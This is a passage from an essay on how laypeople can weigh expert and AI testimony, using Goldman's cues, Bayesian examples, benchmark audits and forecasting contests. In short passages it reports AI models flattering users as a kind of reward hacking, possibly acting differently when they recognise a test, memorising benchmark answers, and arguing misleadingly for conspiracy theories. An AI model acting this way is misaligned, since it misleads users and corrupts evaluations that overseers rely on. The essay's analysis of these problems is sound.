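P(five recommend surgery, if it is worse) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4⁵ = 0.109

The ratio is only 1.56, so her confidence should be 61 per cent, about what a single honest stranger would have given her. Five independent people seldom all agree, but a faker can always produce agreement, so the unanimity should raise her estimate of the chance that the posts are fake from 10 to about 72 per cent. Posts with one or two dissenters might persuade her more, until fakers learn to include dissenters.

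Real independent reviewers also lose credibility with her, because she can't tell them from the fakes. She can avoid this problem by counting only reviewers she can confirm are real, separate people, such as doctors at different hospitals, but she still has to ask whether they consulted the same tool.

### Credentials as the agreement of certifiers

Goldman treats a degree or a licence as another form of agreement. He assumes that established experts certify candidates who have mastered the methods they consider fundamental and know what they regard as the field's basic facts. A layperson who relies on a doctorate is therefore relying on the agreement of the professors who awarded it. As with other forms of agreement, this helps her only if the professors are more likely to approve people who are right than people who are wrong.

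The people who certify experts are usually right, at least about the basics. But if they are wrong, their graduates will tend to be wrong in the same way, because they learned what they were taught. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt, although the profession took credentials seriously. Rivals also often share the same training and disagree about something newer or more specific, which is one reason credentials seldom settle the lasting disputes that Levy describes.

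Language models have no degrees, but they can take exams. A model may score as well as a qualified person, but its score doesn't support the same conclusions. Examiners test only a small sample of what a human candidate needs to know. They infer that she knows the rest and has abilities they never tested, because people generally acquire these things together. A law student who answers 90 per cent of exam questions correctly has normally spent years reading cases, and has probably learned to notice when a client is leaving something out. The best model in the test of Colombian law also answered about 90 per cent correctly, but it didn't learn the law the same way, so a client can't assume that it has the same untested abilities.

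The model may also have seen the answers. Spiro asked models from 2025 to forecast events that had been decided as early as 2019, so some of the outcomes may have been in their training text. Spiro flagged the 27 per cent of questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the average squared error of one model, GPT-4o, rose from 0.183 to 0.242. Answering "50 per cent" to everything would have scored 0.25. This test surely removed some questions that the models got right without having seen the answers, so the true figure is probably between 0.183 and 0.242, but the range shows how much leaked answers could improve a score.

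Suppose that 90 per cent of competent human candidates pass an exam and 15 per cent of incompetent ones do, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 6. If 90 per cent of competent models also pass, but so do 60 per cent of incompetent ones because they trained on similar questions, the ratio for a model's pass is only 1.5. A new exam with unpublished questions would bring the model's ratio closer to the human one.

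What the exam tests matters just as much. According to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, recent models can diagnose about as accurately as doctors from written admission records alone. But someone had already examined those patients and decided what to write down. The result shows only that the models can interpret the notes, whereas a doctor's licence also certifies that she can examine a patient and decide what to record.

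Credentials also count differently when many of the holders are copies of one model. When two hundred doctors pass a licensing exam, the examiners have checked two hundred people, whose errors will only partly overlap. If two hundred clinics instead install one model that passed, the examiners have made only one check, and any gap they missed is present in every clinic.

### Experts who change sides

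Goldman's list of cues leaves out whether an expert has changed sides. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, argues that an expert who has done so sometimes deserves more weight than one who held the same view all along. The change must seem to rest on evidence, and the expert must show no sign of biases that might explain it instead. One of his examples is Richard Muller, a physicist and former climate sceptic who came to accept that the warming is real and that humans are its main cause. Bennington thinks that a layperson should sometimes follow a convert even against the consensus.

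Goldman's analysis gives a reason to take converts seriously. A layperson can seldom tell whether an expert agrees with his colleagues because he checked their work or because he copied them. Muller had publicly rejected the view he later accepted, so he wasn't a follower who would have agreed with it whatever the facts were. His conversion is therefore some evidence that he judged the question independently, which would make his opinion worth counting in addition to the others.

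An expert's change of position is stronger evidence when changing sides is hard on the expert. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts who publicly give up a position lose allies and have to admit a mistake. Of those whose old position is false, 5 per cent eventually do it, and of those whose old position is true, 0.5 per cent do. A conversion then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and should raise a layperson's confidence that the old position is false from 50 to 91 per cent. If changing sides had no such consequences, more experts would do it for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as fashion or a new employer. Suppose this adds 10 percentage points to both rates. They become 15 and 10.5 per cent, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.4, and a conversion raises her confidence only to 59 per cent, because she can't tell the experts who followed the evidence from the others.

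An expert's willingness to risk their reputation can be weaker evidence for a claim when the claim also brings rewards. Bennington discusses Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who has claimed that an alien craft may be in our solar system. Loeb's colleagues criticised him for it, and his willingness to risk his reputation could mean that he has good evidence. But the claim also brought him a great deal of attention, and someone who wanted fame badly enough might accept the criticism to get it. Bennington adds that it isn't clear whether Loeb changed his mind, or how far.

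A campaign can also easily find a single convert. At the invented rate of 0.5 per cent, five out of a thousand experts who are right will still switch to the wrong side, and the campaign can put any one of them on television. A layperson should therefore ask how many experts have switched in each direction, and whether they switched independently or followed one another.

A chatbot that gives up its answer when a user objects doesn't risk losing allies or its reputation among colleagues. Its change of mind may still be informative if it gives way to good objections more often than to bad ones. The user can test this by raising an objection she knows is wrong, on a question she knows the answer to. If the chatbot gives way just as readily, its changes of mind have a likelihood ratio of 1, which means they are not evidence for either side.

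Language models can also easily invent stories of conversion, such as a moving account, under any name, of how a lifelong sceptic came to accept a treatment. An expert who really has changed sides will have publications from before the change, which a layperson can look up.

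## What track records and interests still tell a layperson

A layperson who looks up an expert's old publications can also check whether the expert's predictions came true. Goldman thinks a track record may be the best of his five cues, but it is puzzling how a layperson could use it. To know that an astronomer has usually been right, a layperson seems to need trustworthy opinions of her own about astronomy, which by definition she lacks.

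### How a layperson can know that an expert was right

Goldman's solution is that the same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, people who weren't astronomers could only guess whether it was true. On the day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone who predicted it long before was also right about many other eclipses, people can conclude that she had a way of knowing that they lacked, even if they don't understand her method.

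A layperson can judge repairs the same way. The owner of a broken air conditioner may not know what is wrong with it, but she can tell whether it runs after the technician has worked on it. Judging whether a repair or medical treatment helped requires a comparison with machines or patients that got none, since some start working again or recover on their own.

Goldman adds that luck is a poor explanation for many of these successes, because the questions have so many possible answers. A doctor prescribing a drug chooses among tens of thousands. Suppose a competent doctor picks a drug that works half the time, and a guesser does so once in ten thousand tries. A patient's recovery would then be 5,000 times as likely with the competent doctor as with the guesser. But if three in ten patients recover without treatment, 65 per cent of the competent doctor's patients will recover and 30 per cent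 of the guesser's, so recovery is only about 2.2 times as likely with the competent doctor.

Verifying the track records of a few experts can justify trust in many others. Goldman argues that the people these experts train probably acquire similar knowledge and methods, and that the experts' appraisals of others deserve weight too. A degree's value as evidence of expertise depends on the professors who award it, and laypeople can check some of those professors' track records.

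Goldman concedes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to research the witnesses' records. In a case like John O'Keefe's death, there may be no record to find, because crash reconstructionists seldom learn whether they were right. A court could create one by asking both witnesses to estimate the speeds in several staged collisions and comparing their estimates with the measured speeds. That would show whether they can estimate speeds, though perhaps not for a collision in a blizzard.

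### How long a record has to be

Suppose two sources answer yes-or-no questions, and one is right 70 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Someone wants to find out which is better by comparing their past answers. She accepts a 5 per cent risk of declaring a particular source better when the two are equally good, and she wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real difference. The usual formula gives

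questions for each source = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 278

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 280. Few doctors or crash reconstructionists could produce 280 past answers that were later shown to be right or wrong. If one source were right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, about 15 questions each would be enough, so a short record can still expose someone who is guessing.

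A layperson who only wants a reason to lean one way needs less evidence. Suppose she knows that one source is right 70 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, but not which is which. Each correct answer in a source's lead multiplies the odds that it is the better one by (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.3), or about 1.56. If source A gets 14 out of 20 right and source B gets 12, the odds are 2.4 to 1 that A is better, a probability of 71 per cent. But when the two contradict each other, even the better source is right only 61 per cent of the time, assuming they make mistakes independently. Allowing for the chance that B is the better source, A's answer is about 55 per cent likely to be right.

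Real track records are often short. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares specialists with "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The 169 participants made their forecasts in 2022, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 near-term questions were known. The two groups did about equally well overall. With 38 questions, we can rule out a very large gap between them more easily than a modest one.

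Selection can also produce a long winning streak. Someone could open 1,024 accounts and have a language model post predictions on the same ten yes-or-no questions from each, with a different combination of answers for every account. One account will get all ten right. If the owner then deletes the other 1,023, a layperson sees only a perfect record.

Looking only at the best track records can mislead even when nobody has committed fraud. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a website where people bet on events. It was the sixth-best return in the site's history. He may be very skilled, but the top few of many traders tend to have been lucky as well, so a layperson needs to know how many others tried.

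### From questions with answers to questions without

A track record helps a layperson only if the source is about as reliable on her question as on the questions that could be checked. This is often a reasonable assumption for human experts. An astronomer who predicts eclipses, for example, uses much of the same physics to answer other questions about the sky.

Success on checkable questions is a less reliable guide to performance on other questions for AI systems than for human experts. Developers train AI systems heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical exercises and programs that must pass a test, but they have no equivalent way to reward a system for being right about a question nobody can mark. An AI system's excellent results on checkable questions may therefore partly reflect training that it never had on the others. Models can also sometimes recognise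 that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than elsewhere.

In forecasting, results can change with the type of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how its victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. By late 2026, the best AI systems matched or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, but expected it to improve gradually.

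A patient deciding about surgery wants to know how much pain she will have with the operation and how much without it. A doctor can compare groups of patients who did and didn't have the operation, but the patient will experience only one of the two outcomes, so she can never fully check the doctor's answer about herself.

A track record also applies only to one version of a model, so a layperson who learned to trust the old version would have to start again with the new one. Goldman can assume that an expert's knowledge lasts and that trainees inherit much of it. But as we saw, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 12.5 percentage points less often than a version from seven months earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-6 Astra, was more intelligent but worse in many ways that matter to users.

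### One model, two scores

Developers usually present an AI system's record as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that many systems attempt. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in the other.

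The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. These features made more difference than the level of reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the other harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

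Neither score is wrong. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the other to measure how well a model does with its maker's own tools, and it now publishes both scores with labels. But OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9 per cent. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that figure spread alongside the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. TNW had printed the comparison itself. Astra scored about 8 times as high as Sol when both used the standard harness, but nearly 13 times as high in the published comparison, which mixed the two harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that Sol, too, did far better when it could keep its reasoning.

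A layperson reading a headline can't be expected to know any of this, but she can ask who ran the test and whether the competing model took it under the same conditions. Even then, the score supports only a narrow conclusion. ARC Prize stresses that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

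A test can also have flaws that outsiders would not notice. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix bugs in real software. The model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which succeeds if the program then passes tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI created this set of 500 problems in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 candidates. Three engineers checked each candidate independently.

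OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests or descriptions. One test required a new function to have a particular name that the description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it examined, including Anthropic's and Google's, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, so they must have seen those problems during training.

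The two defects distort the score in opposite directions. About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a programmer who had never seen the answers could expect to solve at most about 84 per cent, apart from lucky guesses. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In at least one case, there were signs that the model had memorized later changes to the software. If one model scored higher than another, a buyer couldn't tell whether it was better at programming or had seen more of the answers.

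OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but a later audit by OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too. This complicates Goldman's hope that verified experts can vouch for others. Experienced engineers had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and their approval still let through dozens of faulty ones. (The audited problems were the likeliest to be faulty, so the rate in the whole set was probably lower.)

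### Predictions made before the answer exists

Forecasting contests avoid the problem of leaked answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that a model can't have learned the answer to a question in training if nobody knows it yet. Such contests are therefore close to Goldman's eclipse example, except that the wait is a few months instead of a century.

The Hindustan Times describes how forecasting companies give their systems snapshots of old data, have them predict events that have since happened, and adjust them until they do better. This is useful practice, but a good score from it isn't a track record in Goldman's sense.

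Metaculus has run a series of contests between AI forecasting programs, or bots, and ten professional forecasters. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It also chooses the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that bots which were merely lucky on the shared questions don't get into the team. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores since the contests began:

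| Contest | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The professionals were still ahead in the latest contest, but a gap of 0.26 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The spring contest had 99 shared questions, and the data were consistent with the bot team being anywhere from 4.87 points worse to 2.37 points better. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of those questions, but the average was nearly even because the bots often won by larger margins. So even here, who came out ahead depends partly on whether we count wins or add up points.

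AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. On 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times, which notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. A bot's rank depends heavily on the comparison group. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3 per cent, but many entrants had answered only a few questions. Among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, below the middle.

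The results of ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, are also in dispute. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably closed the gap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the benchmark compares improving AI systems with an old result. Another problem is that some questions come with a price from a betting market, which is itself a forecast. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that almost all the forecasters on the leaderboard, 442 of them, did worse on these questions than the price they had been given, and none clearly beat it.

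Several contests with different rules now provide evidence that AI can forecast well over a few months. The objections are about whether the best systems have caught up with the best people or only come close. A layperson who wants to know whether a bill will pass by spring has good reason to trust a system with such a record. That record doesn't justify the same trust in forecasts about the next ten years because, as the Hindustan Times points out, competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to be tested over such periods.

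### Checking a sample of the claims

A layperson who can't find a speaker's track record can build a small one by checking the speaker's current claims. Listeners in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed inaccurate claims during a conversation, but they could have looked some of them up afterwards. If a fifth of a speaker's claims are false, a layperson who checks five at random has about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one false claim. Checking ten raises the chance to about 89 per cent.

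A layperson who checks an expert's claims needs to pick them at random, because the expert probably takes the most care over the ones he expects people to remember. She could number the claims in a written report and draw five of the numbers from a hat.

A layperson can learn a good deal by checking a few of an expert's factual claims at random. When ordinary GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories in the experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 23 per cent of its checkable claims were clearly false, compared with 4.5 per cent when it argued against them. Five random checks would have caught a false claim 73 per cent of the time when it argued for the theories and 21 per cent when it argued against them, a ratio of about 3.5. But when the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, just 6 per cent of its claims for the theories were clearly false. Five checks would then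 have found nothing wrong 73 per cent of the time, although most of the theories were false. Random checks will usually miss a misleading argument built from carefully selected true facts.

The method also assumes, as any track record does, that a speaker who is accurate on claims a layperson can look up, such as dates, quotations and published figures, will be accurate on the others. A speaker who knows that laypeople check only these claims can get them all right and still be careless or dishonest about the esoteric claims, which may decide the dispute.

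### When the expert has something to gain

A good track record shows that an expert can find the truth, but not that he will report it this time. Goldman holds that if a layperson has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other reason to trust either one more, she is justified in trusting the other more. He thinks bias is often among the easiest facts about an expert to discover.

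His evidence comes from a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published reports on new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

To see how this gap could affect a layperson's evidence, suppose both groups studied equally good drugs, the nonprofit reports were always right, and companies never condemned a drug that didn't deserve it. Then 38 of every 100 drugs deserved an unfavourable report, but the company-sponsored studies gave one to only 5. A company study that is not unfavourable should raise a layperson's confidence that the drug is sound only from 62 to 65 per cent (62 out of 95). If the study is unfavourable, she can be sure that the drug is bad.

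The difference may have a less sinister cause, since companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. Either way, who paid for a study affects how a layperson should read its result, and findings that go against the sponsor's interest deserve the most trust.

Many of the commentators in the dispute over AI forecasting have a stake in it. Good Judgment, which says the claims for AI are exaggerated, sells human forecasts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in Telling the Future, describes AI's successes in recent contests as closer to exhibition results than to strict tests, although its writer discloses work with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. Yann Riviere of Mantic, another AI forecasting company, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasts over several years. The last two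 are playing down the product they work on, so their caution deserves more weight than the same caution from Good Judgment.

Interests are much harder to see when a whole field shares them. Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because they compete with other fields for money. A layperson who consults a second researcher in the field will hear the same exaggeration. Similarly, all AI companies gain when people trust chatbots, so agreement among their chatbots that chatbots are trustworthy would be weak evidence.

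### Whose interests an AI speaker serves

With a human expert, the interests that matter are mostly the expert's own and the employer's. An AI may have no stake in the answer, but its output can serve whoever wrote its instructions, the company that developed it, or the user reading it.

Whoever writes an AI system's instructions can choose the conclusion it argues for. In the contests with champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the AI systems a policy to defend, and the systems defended it. They cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A voter has to find out who set up the conversation to learn the motive behind it. Examining the model won't reveal this, since the other party may be using the same one.

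A model's developer decides which positions it will argue. As we saw, GPT-4o nearly always tried to promote conspiracy theories when researchers told it to, and the later GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Most people will approve of that change, but a company could use the same power to stop its model arguing for a regulation that would cost the company money. A user who asked about the regulation would then get a fluent case against it and a weak one for it. If the company also told the model to sound impartial, she might never suspect the bias. She can check for it by asking for the best case on each side and comparing them, although an uneven result may only mean that one side is weaker.

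Training can also push a model towards agreeing with its user, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering and agreeable, and said that the company had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. Models in the 2025 debates similarly tended to side with a judge who disagreed with them. This tendency resembles the reward hacking that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied in 2026.

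Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time when someone asks a neutral question. When a user reveals which answer she prefers, it simply agrees with her half the time and otherwise answers as before:

P(chatbot agrees, if she is right) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

P(chatbot agrees, if she is wrong) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The ratio is 1.5, so the chatbot's agreement should raise her confidence from 50 to 60 per cent. The same answer to a neutral question would have raised it to 80 per cent. If the chatbot disagrees with her, the ratio is 4 against her view, and she should be 80 per cent confident that she is wrong. Like the drug company's unfavourable study, an answer that goes against the pressure to agree keeps its full value as evidence. A patient who dreads surgery should ask about it without mentioning her fears, or at least take the chatbot more seriously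 when it recommends the operation.

### What a disclosure would have to contain

Scientific journals ask researchers to declare who paid for their work, and a similar rule for AI seems an obvious remedy. A label stating only that a speaker used AI would do little. If nearly all experts use it, whether they are right or wrong, the label has a likelihood ratio of about 1. To be useful, a disclosure has to contain facts that differ between trustworthy and untrustworthy speakers, and that a layperson can understand. Depending on what the speaker is relying on, these would include:

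- who chose the conclusion, and whether they chose it before or after asking the model an open question
- which model and version the speaker used, who paid for the work, and what instructions the model received
- for a record of predictions, who kept it, when the speaker made each prediction, and how many other accounts or versions the same person was running
- for a test score, who ran the test, in what set-up, and what a rival scored in the same set-up

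A layperson won't read forty pages of instructions, and may not recognise a slanted instruction if she does. Someone she has reason to trust would have to read them and report the relevant facts in a sentence or two, and those facts would have to be repeated with the claim. ARC Prize labelled both of Astra's scores, but the higher one still circulated without its label.

Somebody also has to check that the disclosure is true, because a dishonest witness can deny having had AI help as easily as an honest one. In the earlier worked example, a juror who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the winner of an exchange had AI help could be only 57 per cent confident in him, compared with 70 per cent if she knew that he had none. Suppose the winner tells her that he had none, and half of the people who did have help would say the same. The chance that he had help falls from one half to one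 third, and her confidence rises only to 60 per cent.

Courts have better means of checking than most laypeople. A judge could order a witness to hand over his exchanges with a chatbot, as judges already do with documents. The judge could also require both witnesses to file their conclusions with the court before either uses AI to defend them. Jurors would then know if a witness changed his conclusion after speaking to the lawyer who hired him, though this wouldn't show which conclusion is right.
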